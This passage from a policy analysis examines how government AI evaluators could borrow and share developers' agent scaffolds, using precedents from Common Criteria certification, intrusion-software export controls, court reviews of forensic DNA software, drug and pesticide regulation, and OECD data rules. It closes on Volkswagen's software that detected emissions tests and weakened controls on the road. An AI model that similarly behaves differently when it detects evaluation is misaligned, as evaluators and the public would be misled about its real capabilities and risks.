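The manufacturer first writes a "security target", which lists the product's security features, the threats they should resist and the conditions in which people will use it. Governments and companies have written templates, called protection profiles, that set minimum requirements for many products. The manufacturer then pays a licensed laboratory to check the claims, and a national certification body supervises the work.

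The amount of evidence depends on the assurance level, which ranges from 1 to 7. At level 2, the laboratory gets the product, its manuals, a description of its design and the manufacturer's test records. From level 4, it also gets source code. The laboratory writes a detailed report for the certification body, which decides whether to issue a certificate.

| Material | Laboratory | Certification body | Public and other governments |
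|---|---|---|---|
| Design documents | Yes | If it needs them | No |
| Source code | From level 4 | If it needs it | No |
| Laboratory's full report | Writes it | Yes | No |
| Security target | Yes | Yes | Yes, sometimes with secrets removed |
| Certification report | Yes | Writes it | Yes |

About 30 countries recognise these certificates under an agreement revised in 2014. Some, including Britain since 2019, accept certificates without issuing any. Members trust the results because every laboratory follows the same manual and experts from other countries periodically inspect each certification body. During an inspection, the experts follow real evaluations and see some confidential material, but their governments don't need the evidence for every product.

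Worldwide recognition of certificates generally stops at level 2 unless the product meets a protection profile that the members developed together, so it covers few evaluations that depend on source code. European countries have recognised higher levels among themselves. A member can refuse to recognise a certificate on national security grounds, which would be a large exception for tests of hacking ability.

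CAISSI and AISI could use a similar arrangement for Larkfield's scaffold. CAISSI would keep the scaffold and the full transcripts, and publish the score with the model version, scaffold version, token budget, number of attempts and a description of the tasks. AISI's staff would occasionally watch a real test under an NDA. AISI could then rely on CAISSI's other scores without obtaining every developer's tools. The international network's guidance on best practice could become the shared manual, but inspections of this kind don't appear in the published agreements between AI institutes.

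Certified products can still have serious flaws. In 2017 researchers found one in a cryptographic library from Infineon, a German chip maker, although Germany had given high-level security certificates to products that used the library. The flaw could let an attacker work out secret keys, and it affected about 750,000 Estonian identity cards. The researchers discovered it by studying keys that the chips had produced, without the source code that a certification laboratory would receive.

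AI evaluators have even more reason to worry about missing something, because elicitation is an open-ended search, while a Common Criteria laboratory mostly checks a list of claims. An institute could follow the shared manual perfectly and never try the prompt that would have doubled the model's score. Mutual recognition is therefore better for avoiding repeated routine tests than for settling whether a model near a risk threshold is dangerous. When a model is near a threshold, another institute should try to elicit its capabilities with that institute's own tools.

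### Export controls on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to restrict tools for "intrusion software". Companies had been selling spyware to repressive governments, and the members wanted to stop the sales. Their definition covered software that evades detection or defeats a device's protections, and that also takes or changes data or makes a program run someone else's commands.

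The members controlled the systems and programs used to create, operate or deliver intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself. This included the control centre that a police force might buy but left out the spyware on a victim's laptop.

The definition covered software based on what it did, regardless of why someone had made it. A researcher who finds a flaw often writes a working attack to prove the flaw is real, and that attack does much the same things as spyware. Explaining to a foreign software company how to develop the attack could count as exporting controlled technology, even if the researcher only wanted the company to fix the flaw.

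The US Commerce Department proposed its version in May 2015 and received more than 250 comments, many of them hostile. Google warned that it might need thousands of export licences. Later that year, HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Japan because the export rules were so complex. The department abandoned the proposal, and the United States went back to the other members to renegotiate.

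In December 2017 the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to exempt technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also replaced the control on software for "operating" intrusion software with a narrower one on software for commanding and controlling it. The United States' own rules took effect in March 2022, with a licence exception for many cybersecurity exports. The exception doesn't cover embargoed countries, and it restricts exports to many governments that Washington distrusts. It also doesn't apply if the exporter has reason to know that the tool will be used on a system without the owner's permission.

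The 2017 exemptions suit some kinds of AI testing better than others. If a model finds an unknown flaw in a real program during one of AISI's tests, the exemptions let AISI explain the attack to the company responsible for fixing it. Sending the same details to CAISSI to check a score is harder to describe as disclosing a vulnerability, because CAISSI won't fix the program. The exemptions also cover only technology, not software such as a scaffold. The American licence exception would probably be enough for a hacking scaffold sent from Washington to London, but an institute elsewhere might need a licence.

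Working American rules came more than eight years after the first controls. Governments that want to control AI hacking tools could save much of that time by including an exception for official testing and reproduction from the start.

### Differences between AI and security products

A Common Criteria evaluation often takes many months, and the certificate covers one version of a product, usually for up to five years. Scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex can change several times in a week, so hardly anyone would still be using a version by the time a laboratory had certified it.

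Common Criteria lets a manufacturer keep its certificate after a small change if it explains why the change doesn't affect security. It's hard to know in advance which changes to a scaffold are small. For example, OpenCode's handling of cut-off replies, a seemingly minor detail, apparently lowered one model's score. An evaluator can at least keep an old copy of the scaffold if the scaffold's licence allows it.

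Government testers can't keep a copy of a hosted model. Huawei's binaries ran on equipment in Britain, where testers could copy them and calculate their hashes. A second team testing a closed AI model can't check whether the developer has changed something without notice since the first test. Many developers offer dated versions that they promise not to change, but the team has to trust that promise.

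Finally, two correct runs of an AI test can give different results. The Huawei centre could treat an unexplained difference between two binaries as a sign that something was wrong. An AI evaluator expects some difference, because models choose their words partly at random. Suppose two teams have the same model, scaffold and tasks, and each run has a 45% chance of capturing the flag. If each team makes ten runs, their totals will differ by three or more about a quarter of the time. Six flags for one team and three for the other would therefore be weak evidence that their set-ups differ.

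More runs would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each team needs roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

That is about 40 runs each for rates of 60% and 30%, and nearly 390 each for rates of 55% and 45%. The larger comparison would cost less than $8,000 at the average of $10 that AISI paid for a 50-million-token run. It would probably be harder to persuade Larkfield to keep the same unreleased model available until both teams had finished.

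## Precedents from forensic software

Criminal courts have dealt with testing software with secret code for about two decades. Unlike the testers of Falcon and Huawei's equipment, they can order a company to hand over its code. Police laboratories use programs to analyse DNA and breath samples. The makers often claim the code as a trade secret, and defendants want to check it before prosecutors use its results against them.

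### Software for mixed DNA

A DNA laboratory measures a sample at a set of places on the genome, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. If the DNA comes from one person, an analyst can simply compare the alleles with a suspect's. But a gun that several people have handled may carry a mixture in which their alleles overlap, and when there is very little DNA, some alleles don't show up and stray ones appear. Probabilistic genotyping software models these effects, tries out many combinations of DNA that could have produced the measurements, and reports a likelihood ratio:

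LR = P(measurements | suspect contributed) / P(measurements | unrelated stranger contributed instead)

A ratio of 1,000 means that the measurements are 1,000 times more likely if the suspect's DNA is in the mixture. (It doesn't mean that the odds are 1,000 to 1 that the DNA is there, because those also depend on the other evidence.)

The likelihood ratio that DNA software produces has no true value to check it against, whereas a technician can check a breath-test machine against a blood test. Laboratories can mix DNA from known people and see whether the software identifies them, but this is a much looser test of the ratio itself. AI evaluators have a similar problem because nobody knows the most a model can do. For example, a model that captures six flags in ten runs might capture nine with a different scaffold.

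### TrueAllele and State v. Pickett

In April 2017, police in Jersey City arrested Corey Pickett after a fatal shooting. Some of the DNA from two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to a company called Cybergenetics. After its program, TrueAllele, linked Pickett to a revolver and the mask, his lawyers asked for the source code.

According to the appeal court's opinion in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), Cybergenetics first offered to let an expert look at TrueAllele's code at a time and place of the company's choosing, while a company representative watched and a camera recorded. The expert could take only handwritten notes and had to give them to the company afterwards. A breach carried an automatic penalty of $1 million. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, and Mark Perlin, one of the company's founders, estimated that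 reading them at ten lines an hour would take about eight and a half years.

Cybergenetics later gave up its claim to the notes and let the inspection take place at the prosecutor's office. It kept the $1 million penalty, which applied even to negligent mistakes, and wanted the defence to take out $3 million of liability insurance. Pickett's expert, the systems engineer Nathan Adams, also objected that a reviewer couldn't run the code or email a biologist or statistician about it. Access on terms like these would be useless to an AI evaluator, who has to run a scaffold to get a score.

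The trial judge refused to order better access, but the appeal court reversed that decision in February 2021. It reasoned that published studies might show that TrueAllele's method was sound without showing that the program carried it out correctly. Prosecutors relied on 36 validation studies. Seven had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those. Eighteen courts elsewhere had refused to order an independent review of the code. The New Jersey judges were unpersuaded by those rulings, which they called a "house of cards" because the courts had relied largely on Perlin's testimony, the same studies and one another's decisions.

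The judges thought the code would be safe under a protective order, which sets the terms of access and lets the court punish anyone who breaks them. They pointed to the federal court for northern California, which hears some of the world's most valuable patent disputes. Its model order for such cases sets no financial penalty and lets experts print parts of the code.

Under the ruling, a defendant must show a particular need for access, and the judge considers the expert evidence for disclosure, how specific the request is, how to protect the secret, and anything unusual about the case. Pickett met this test. The court ordered disclosure of the code along with test records, bug reports and change logs, and left the trial judge to write the protective order. An AI evaluator should ask for the same records, since a list of past bugs in a scaffold would show it where to look first.

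Thirteen days later, prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). Their argument had some merit regarding STRmix, one of TrueAllele's competitors.

### New York's Forensic Statistical Tool

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner wrote its own DNA program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and used it in thousands of prosecutions. Although the office was a public body with no competitors, it fought to keep the code secret. In 2016 a federal judge ordered it to give the defence in a gun case access to the code, and Adams reviewed it under a protective order. The news organisation ProPublica then persuaded the judge to lift the protective order, and the code became public in October 2017.

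Adams had found a function in FST that the program's users had not mentioned and that was missing from its published descriptions. If the frequencies of the alleles at a locus added up to more than 0.97, FST left that locus out of the calculation without notice.

Dropping a locus can change the result because such programs multiply the ratios from all the loci. Suppose 14 loci give a combined ratio of 10,000, and the fifteenth gives 0.01 because the suspect's alleles seem to be missing there. The full result is 100, but the program reports 10,000 if it drops the fifteenth locus. Dropping a locus that pointed towards the suspect would lower the result instead, so the effect depends on the sample, but the Appellate Division concluded that FST had overestimated the likelihood of guilt.

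The function may also have been added to the code after the office's validation study, in which case the study, however careful, tested a different program from the one analysts later used.

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner (OCME) began using STRmix in casework in January 2017. It had to validate STRmix first, so the review of the code for FST, its in-house program, may not have been its only reason for switching. Public evaluators that write their own scaffolds avoid a developer's trade secrets, but the history of FST suggests that outsiders may still need a court order to find out what the code does.

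### STRmix's access terms and coding faults

Government scientists in New Zealand and South Australia developed STRmix, which is now the most widely used program of its kind in the United States. Its owners let defence teams inspect the software and manuals under a short NDA (STRmix, 2021), but access to the source code requires a separate NDA. A fuller agreement (STRmix, 2020) allows experts to inspect confidential material to give evidence in one pending case.

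The makers have been fairly open about mistakes. STRmix's *Summary of miscodes*, last updated in May 2024, lists fifteen coding faults that affected reported likelihood ratios. One early fault made the program count a suspect's alleles twice in some mixtures. An outside laboratory found it by repeating calculations by hand. The makers also sometimes change the calculation itself. When STRmix revised how version 2.4.08 handled certain mixtures, it described the effects in its trial as small, but the largest took a ratio from 114 to 0.2. Both numbers are weak evidence in a field where ratios can run into the trillions, but the change moved the result from favouring the prosecution to favouring the defence.

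Defence experts examined the STRmix code in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (2025), a case about the murder of a family of four. Adams had three days with the code in November 2022 but couldn't build a working copy, so couldn't confirm that it was the code the laboratory had used. The Huawei centre had the same difficulty. The judge put much of the blame on Adams, who hadn't gone back to the makers for help in the eight months before submitting a report. A second expert, Paul Martin, asked for help and got it. Martin thought the code was well written, but had been hired only to form a general impression of it, not to look for bugs. The defence conceded that it had found none, and after twelve days of hearings the judge admitted the STRmix evidence.

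Adams had suggested that earlier reviews of STRmix had revealed serious flaws, but said that NDAs and protective orders from those cases prevented any description of them, so the judge understandably gave them little weight. But if agreements cover only one case, each review has to start without the findings of earlier ones. AI evaluators could easily face the same problem. If AISI found a fault in Larkfield's scaffold, it couldn't warn its American counterpart unless its NDA allowed that.

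Running the program gave the defence one of its better moments. The laboratory had excluded a member of the family from one of the DNA mixtures. While questioning the analyst, a defence lawyer trained in STRmix entered the data on a laptop in court, and the program gave a ratio of 9,730 in favour of that person's presence. The analyst said the laboratory had since changed its rules and would no longer exclude the person. Reading the code would not have exposed the problem, because the code had worked as intended.

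### Breath tests and State v. Chun

New Jersey's courts had ordered a code review long before *Pickett*. In *State v. Chun*, drivers accused of drunk driving challenged the Alcotest 7110, a breath-test machine made by Draeger. The state's Supreme Court had Draeger disclose the source code to independent reviewers, who found faults, including a memory error that could make the final result wrong when the machine took a third breath sample. The machine normally took two samples and asked for a third if the first two differed too much.

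In 2008 the court ruled that the Alcotest was reliable enough to use as evidence on certain conditions. Draeger had to correct the memory error, and prosecutors had to recalculate results that depended on a third sample. Prosecutors also had to give defendants records showing that the police had calibrated the machine properly. An AI evaluator could similarly publish a score with any known faults and, where possible, a corrected figure.

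### Testing the program or reading its code

Vendors argue that validation on known samples matters more than reading code. Cybergenetics' *Access to TrueAllele Software by Legal Teams* (2023) takes this position, and a TrueAllele expert witness asks in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable* why anyone would read code for ten years when they could test the program on data. This is a good argument, because a laboratory that tests the program on mixtures of DNA from known people can catch a wrong answer whether it comes from the mathematics, the code or the laboratory's own equipment. Someone reading the code can easily overlook a mistake in 170,000 lines and learns nothing about the equipment.

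The three programs with documented faults give a mixed verdict:

| Software | Fault | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| STRmix | Fifteen errors that affected the reported ratio | Testing and recalculation, according to the judge in *Caneiro* |
| FST | An undisclosed function that dropped some loci | Code review, after validation studies had missed it |
| Alcotest 7110 | A possible wrong result after a third breath sample | Code review |

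STRmix is the vendors' best example of software whose faults can be found without its source code. A scientist at California's justice department found three faults by redoing every calculation in Excel, which was possible because STRmix writes out each step. The judges in *Pickett* first wrote that analysts had discovered STRmix's errors after a court forced it to reveal its code, but later in the same opinion accepted that testing had detected them first. STRmix (2021) published a rebuttal of the briefs' claims about it. But Adams had told the court in *Pickett* that reading the code in 2015 revealed problems that nobody could have found any other way. Because of the NDAs, outsiders can't tell who is right.

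FST and the Alcotest had the kind of fault that testing tends to miss, one that appears only in unusual conditions. If a fault affects a share *q* of samples, the chance that *n* random test samples all avoid it is

(1 − *q*)^*n*

One study of STRmix pooled 2,825 mixtures from 31 laboratories. A random sample of that size would have only about a 6% chance of missing a fault that affects one mixture in 1,000, but about a 75% chance if the fault affects one in 10,000. Someone also has to notice the wrong answer, which is hard when the correct likelihood ratio is unknown.

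Comparing programs has limited value. In another case, the TrueAllele witness ran five public programs on DNA from a gun. All five linked the defendant to the gun, but their ratios ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a ten-billionfold difference in the strength of the evidence.

The vendors' argument also depends on who does the testing and who can see the results. Developers of STRmix wrote or co-wrote 95 of the more than 100 papers about it that the judge in *Caneiro* considered. In a 2021 draft, NIST found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliably laboratories interpret DNA mixtures, including with this software. Many peer-reviewed studies left out the detailed results that others would need to check them. Simply Forensic notes that laboratories often withhold this data to protect genetic privacy, so trade secrets are only part of the problem. NIST published the final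 version, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2024), after considering 63 sets of comments and several newer studies.

For agent scaffolds, the vendors are mostly right. Much of what happens in a test depends on the model, and nobody can predict from a scaffold's code how many flags a model will capture. An evaluator that could either run Larkfield's scaffold or read its code, but not both, should run it and keep the complete transcripts, which serve much the same purpose as STRmix's written-out calculations. The evaluator would still want to read the code to look for rare faults and for signs that Larkfield wrote it with well-known tests in mind. Unlike AI evaluators, DNA laboratories can publish their test data without spoiling the test.

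### Wexler's case against the privilege

Rebecca Wexler, a law professor, argued in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018) that courts shouldn't recognise a trade-secret privilege in criminal cases. A privilege lets someone withhold relevant evidence. Once a company has shown that its code is a trade secret, courts typically require the defendant to prove a need for it, which is hard to do without having seen the code. The judges in *Pickett* kept this requirement but found that Pickett had met it.

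According to Wexler, the privilege developed in civil cases, where the two sides are often business rivals. Its use in criminal cases is recent. An early example was a 2015 ruling in California that let Cybergenetics withhold TrueAllele's code from a murder defendant. A defendant isn't a competitor and has little use for the code outside the trial. Protective orders already guard more valuable secrets in civil lawsuits, so the privilege adds little except a way for companies to hide embarrassing faults. Wexler also objects that the privilege signals that a company's property matters more under the law than a defendant's liberty.

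A vendor could reply that a leak might destroy a small company whose main asset is its code, and that companies facing this risk might stop selling to the police. Perlin told the court in *Pickett* that at least ten other groups had developed similar software. These risks are a fair reason for strict conditions but a weak one for withholding the code completely, because courts make direct competitors show each other their code in patent cases.

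Abolishing the privilege, as Wexler proposes, would not settle the terms of an inspection. Even though the prosecutors in *Pickett* were willing to allow one, the two sides spent months arguing over notes, penalties and supervision. Developers and public evaluators are likely to have the same arguments, so a promise of "access" to a scaffold means little until they agree what the evaluator may do with it.

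### The FBI's secret hacking tool

In *United States v. Michaud*, the secret was the government's own hacking tool. In February 2015 the FBI seized a child abuse website on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations. The FBI kept the site running for about two weeks and used the tool to make visitors' computers reveal their real internet addresses. One address led investigators to Jay Michaud, a school employee in Washington State.

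Michaud's lawyers asked for all of the tool's code. The FBI offered the part that collected the address but withheld the exploit, which broke into the computer. The lawyers wanted to know whether the exploit had done more than the warrant allowed, or had left the computer open to others who could have put files on it. The FBI answered that the exploit was irrelevant to those questions and that revealing it would endanger other investigations.

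In May 2016 Judge Robert Bryan decided in United States v. Michaud that the government was entitled to keep the exploit secret but that the defence needed it for a fair trial, so he excluded the evidence obtained with the tool. Prosecutors dropped the case in March 2017 rather than disclose the code. Michaud's success was unusual. In other cases from the same operation, several judges refused to order disclosure because they didn't think the exploit mattered to the defence.

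A protective order suits TrueAllele better than it suits an exploit. If an expert leaked TrueAllele's code, Cybergenetics would lose some of its advantage over competitors, but the program would still analyse DNA. Tor's developers, however, could fix the flaw behind a leaked exploit and make the tool useless within days. A scaffold like Larkfield's is closer to TrueAllele in this respect, while the NSA's classified hacking tests are closer to the exploit because a leak could make them useless.

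### A defendant's rights

Prosecutors in the Pickett and Michaud cases risked losing their evidence because they relied on secret tools. Pickett had a constitutional right to present a complete defence, and the judge had to decide whether TrueAllele was reliable before a jury could hear its results. Michaud never saw the exploit but still benefited, because the court could exclude what the FBI had found with it.

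A public AI evaluator has no equivalent rights. When NIST's center tests a model, there is no trial and no judge who must decide whether the test was good enough. The center can't cross-examine Larkfield's engineers or ask a court to compel disclosure of the scaffold under a protective order. The EU AI Office can demand information, but if it proposed a fine, the developer would be the one with the right to be heard.

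The incentives also differ. Cybergenetics needed courts to accept TrueAllele, which gave it a reason to compromise. Larkfield may be better off refusing. If it withholds its scaffold, the evaluator has to use a simpler one, the model captures two flags instead of six, and the official result makes the model look safer.

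## Precedents from regulated products

Larkfield can withhold its scaffold and still sell the model, even if the government's test is weak as a result. A pesticide or drug maker can't sell a new product until it has given a regulator the evidence about it, including trade secrets.

| Product | What officials can refuse | What they get from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Pesticides | Registration | The formula and safety studies |
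| Medicines | Approval | Trial results, manufacturing methods and entry to factories |
| Other chemicals | In many countries, permission to sell | Safety studies from inspected laboratories |
| Cars | A certificate for each new model | Test results and a description of the emission controls |
| Voting machines | State certification | Source code, if the state asks for it |

Even with this power, regulators have had to work out how much they can publish or share abroad, and some companies have cheated.

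### Monsanto's pesticide studies

Monsanto spent more than $23.6 million on the health, safety and environmental studies it submitted to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register its pesticides. A 1978 law let the EPA publish much of this material and, under certain conditions, rely on it when a rival applied to sell a similar product. Monsanto sued, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without the fair payment that the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property for public use.

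In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property. It reasoned that an owner can sell a trade secret or put it in a trust, and that the law of Missouri, where Monsanto was based, recognised the company's rights. Whether the EPA would "take" that property by publishing a study or using it for a rival's application depended on what Monsanto could reasonably have expected when it submitted the study. Those expectations depended on the submission date because Congress had changed the rules twice.

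| When Monsanto submitted the study | What the law promised | Could publication or use for a rival be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 22, 1972 | Nothing about safety studies | No |
| October 22, 1972 to September 30, 1978 | No publication of trade secrets, and no use for a rival without consent | Yes |
| From October 1, 1978 | Limited periods of exclusive use and compensation, but the EPA could publish most safety data at any time | No |

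Monsanto knew the terms when it submitted the most recent studies. It could accept those terms in exchange for the right to sell the pesticide in the United States, or keep a study secret and sell only abroad. The Court held that this exchange "can hardly be called a taking", provided the conditions were rationally related to a legitimate government interest.

For the oldest studies, the only possible source of a promise of confidentiality was the Trade Secrets Act. The Court didn't treat the Act's penalties for officials as a guarantee to companies, because Congress could always authorize disclosure later. Justice O'Connor dissented on this point and would have treated publishing the oldest studies as a taking too. Her dissent is somewhat persuasive, since the government conceded that in practice it hadn't published such studies.

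The studies from 1972 to 1978 were different because the law directed companies to mark their trade secrets and explicitly guaranteed that the EPA wouldn't publish them or use them for a rival without consent. Monsanto could reasonably rely on that promise, so the government might have to pay if it broke the guarantee.

Even so, Monsanto couldn't stop the EPA. When the government takes property for a public purpose, the owner can normally claim money but can't get a court order to prevent it. The 1978 law also required a rival to offer payment for using many of the studies, and an arbitrator would settle any dispute. Monsanto could claim money from the government only if that payment was too low, and no arbitration had yet taken place.

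### Promises to AI developers

Suppose CAISI borrows Larkfield's scaffold in 2026 under an NDA with no end date, and in 2028 Congress orders the center to publish the scaffolds used to produce its results. Publishing the 2026 scaffold could be a taking, and the government might owe Larkfield the value of the trade secret. If Larkfield submitted a newer scaffold after the law changed, in exchange for permission to sell its model, the government would probably owe nothing for publishing it.

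*Monsanto* also covers what an agency does internally. If the NDA lets CAISSI run the scaffold only on Larkfield's models, running it on a rival's model would break a promise much like the one in the 1972 law. Congress could adapt the pesticide rules to let the center use a borrowed scaffold on any model and have an arbitrator set the fee.

Officials should therefore promise no more secrecy than they need to. For example, they could agree to protect a scaffold for two years, or reserve the right to share it with named allies. A developer might cite the intellectual property and nondisclosure requirements in the June 2026 executive order as an explicit guarantee.

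Courts have since set some limits on *Monsanto*. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to let the government demand part of farmers' raisin crops as a condition of selling the rest, and distinguished raisins from hazardous products such as pesticides. A model that can break into company networks seems closer to a pesticide. But danger alone may not justify forced disclosure. In 2002, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies reveal each brand's ingredients and let the state publish them. A law that let officials examine scaffolds but limited what they could publish would be legally safer.

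The EPA had leverage because it controlled registration. CAISI can't offer developers permission to sell in return for a scaffold, so it can't rely on the reasoning the Court applied to Monsanto's newest studies.

### What medicines regulators publish

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) receive far more information than they publish. Both keep detailed manufacturing methods confidential. The EMA has published clinical reports since 2016, with a long interruption for most medicines, including reports on medicines that it rejected or that companies withdrew. Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data* lists study reports, protocols and statistical methods among the published material. The EMA doesn't yet publish data on individual patients.

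Companies can ask the EMA to redact commercial secrets, but they have to explain precisely how publication would harm them. The agency rejects a request if the information is already public or the explanation is inadequate. Quigley (2023) reports in *Policy 0070 relaunch* that companies asked for redactions in 7 of 46 cases involving Covid-19 medicines in 2022, and that the EMA agreed in 3. The redactions affected 21 of 206,771 pages, about one in 10,000.

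An AI evaluator would probably need more redactions than that. A medicine's secrets are mostly in the manufacturing part of the application, which is separate from the clinical reports, while an AI transcript can contain Larkfield's entire system prompt. The evaluator could still adopt the EMA's procedure, so that Larkfield would have to justify each redaction and the evaluator would decide whether to allow it. In METR's evaluations for OpenAI, by contrast, OpenAI made the final decision.

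The FDA has traditionally been more secretive about the medicines it turns down. It sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why it can't approve the medicine in its current form. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA's Evolving Complete Response Letter Disclosure Practices* (2025), the agency used to release such a letter only if it later approved the medicine. That left companies to describe their own rejections. The FDA cites a 2015 analysis in which companies' announcements left out 85% of the agency's concerns about safety and efficacy. When the agency had asked for a new trial, companies did not mention this about 40% of the time.

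A developer that summarises a government's test of its own model has a similar incentive, so AI evaluators have good reason to publish their own accounts. But the FDA's recent experience suggests that a promise to publish may not last:

- In July 2025 it released about 200 old letters, and that September the FDA promised to release new ones promptly, without the trade secrets.
- In April 2026 it stopped after an unnamed drug company petitioned for a larger role in the process and full redaction of confidential information. It published another 14 letters in July, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after transparency policy paused* (2026).
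- On October 2, FDA's *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026) repeated the commitment to openness.
- By November 12 the releases appeared to have stopped again, according to Liu (2026), in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*.

The FDA planned a rule to clarify its power to release the letters, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. The rule would also end the presumption that an application's existence is confidential. AI evaluators face the same issue when a nondisclosure agreement covers the fact that a test took place. The FDA can obtain a company's secrets because it controls access to the market, but it still needs clear legal authority and steady political support to publish what it learns.

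### Sending inspection reports to Europe

Regulators also inspect the factories that make medicines, and their reports can describe secret processes. The Pink Sheet reported that, until 2017, the FDA removed trade secrets from its inspection reports before sending them to EU regulators, so European officials could miss details they needed to judge a factory for themselves.

Congress had already created an exception to this in 2012 with section 708(c) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which allows the FDA to give certain trade secrets to a foreign government that has the authority and demonstrated ability to protect them. In August 2017 the FDA certified the EMA and the European Commission's health department, and both signed a confidentiality commitment.

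The text, which the FDA has published, addresses several problems CAISSI and AISI would face if they shared Larkfield's scaffold. The European bodies promised to use trade secrets from inspections only for regulatory work. If a journalist asked for a report, the bodies would rely in good faith on any suitable exception in the EU's access-to-documents law to withhold it. They would also tell the FDA promptly if a change in EU law made the commitment hard to keep, or if a court or parliament demanded the material, unless telling the FDA would harm the proceedings.

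The EMA couldn't immediately pass the trade secrets to national regulators. Brennan (2017), in *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information*, notes that the FDA first had to sign an agreement with each EU country. Britain's regulator signed its agreement in late 2017, and the text the FDA posted (2017) also covers American material that reached Britain through the EMA. By July 2019, under a separate mutual recognition agreement, the FDA had judged inspectors in all 28 EU countries good enough to rely on.

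CAISI has no equivalent of section 708(c), so it needs Larkfield's consent to send the scaffold to AISI. Congress could give CAISI a similar power, which would also satisfy the Trade Secrets Act. New NDAs would have to allow that sharing.

AISI might still fail one of the conditions. The European bodies certified that they had the authority to obtain the inspection secrets by other means, which they had because companies need European approval to sell their medicines there. AISI can't order any developer to hand over a scaffold, and the EU AI Office may not be able to either. Under the same condition, CAISI could share a scaffold only with countries whose testers already had the power to demand it.

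### The OECD's system for chemical safety studies

Chemicals regulators often rely on one another's studies without exchanging factory secrets. The OECD's *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data* (1981) requires member countries to accept a safety study from another member if the laboratory used OECD test methods and followed OECD rules on good laboratory practice. The OECD says that all 38 of its members and seven other countries now take part, and it estimated in 2019 that the system saved governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

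A country must accept the study but can draw its own conclusions, so it can ban a chemical that another country allows on the same evidence. Similarly, AISI could accept that CAISSI had properly recorded six flags in ten runs and still decide for itself whether the model was dangerous.

The laboratory rules cover how people plan, run and record a study. A study director is responsible for the whole study and approves a written plan. The laboratory keeps the original records, and a quality assurance programme independent of the study checks that staff follow the rules. The rules also distinguish planned changes from accidental departures. An AI evaluator following these rules would fix the token budget and the number of attempts before the first run, have someone outside the team check the logs, and keep every transcript. If OpenCode cut off a model's replies during the test, the evaluator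 would record that as a departure from the plan.

These rules grew partly out of scandals in the 1970s, when American officials discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, a large testing company, had fabricated results. According to the Government of Canada, a 1989 decision required each country to inspect laboratories and audit studies, and limited mutual acceptance to countries that did so. Experts from other countries evaluate each national inspection programme every ten years under an OECD scheme.

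Common Criteria certificates rest on similar checks, but the OECD system deals more directly with danger because its studies measure harm to people and the environment. Its test methods would be hard to copy for AI elicitation. The OECD has agreed on more than 160 and amends the collection almost every year, but elicitation changes faster, so a method could be out of date before every country had approved it. The OECD's rules on planning and records would last longer because they don't depend on which scaffold currently works best.

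The OECD's *Recommandation du Conseil relative à l'échange de données confidentielles* (1983) proposes six principles for exchanging confidential data between regulators in different countries, and most would suit scaffolds well. The receiving country may use the data only to assess dangers and protect people or the environment. It must justify each request, keep the data at least as secret as the sending country does, and not pass it to a third country. The sending country consults the company first, but the company has no veto. METR would have been in a much stronger position if OpenAI had had only a right to be consulted about METR's reports.

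One principle is that a country may request only data that it could collect or use under its own law or normal administrative practice. This could cause trouble for Britain, because Larkfield could object that AISI has no power to demand a scaffold. AISI could answer that borrowing private tools is part of its normal practice.

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council Concerning Access and the Protection of Proprietary Rights* (1983, revised 2021) also separates publishing a study from permission to use it. It calls for the greatest possible disclosure of safety data, and for governments to reject required studies from a company that can't show it has the right to use them. A rival can then read a published study but can't use it to register its own product. This protects the value of a chemical study, which comes largely from satisfying regulators. The same rule wouldn't protect a published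 scaffold, because a rival could copy the method into its own product without regulatory approval.

Countries can keep a chemical off the market until they get the data, which gives them leverage. Companies cooperate with the common system because it saves them from repeating expensive studies. AI developers currently have less to gain from mutual acceptance because no country in this comparison requires a government test before a model goes on sale.

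### Volkswagen's hidden software

A car maker needs a certificate from the EPA before it can sell a new model in the United States. In its application, it must describe any software that makes the emission controls less effective in normal driving. Volkswagen didn't disclose such software in its diesel cars, so the regulators' legal right to the information didn't help them.

In the official test, the car stood on rollers in a laboratory while a driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software checked for signs of this test using the car's speed, how long the engine had run, the air pressure and the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves on rollers. When the software detected the test, the emission controls worked properly. On the road, the software weakened them, and the cars released much more nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs.

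In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation paid for the work. One Volkswagen released 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and another released 5 to 20 times. Both had passed laboratory tests on rollers. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so the equipment or the driving was unlikely to have caused the Volkswagens' high readings.

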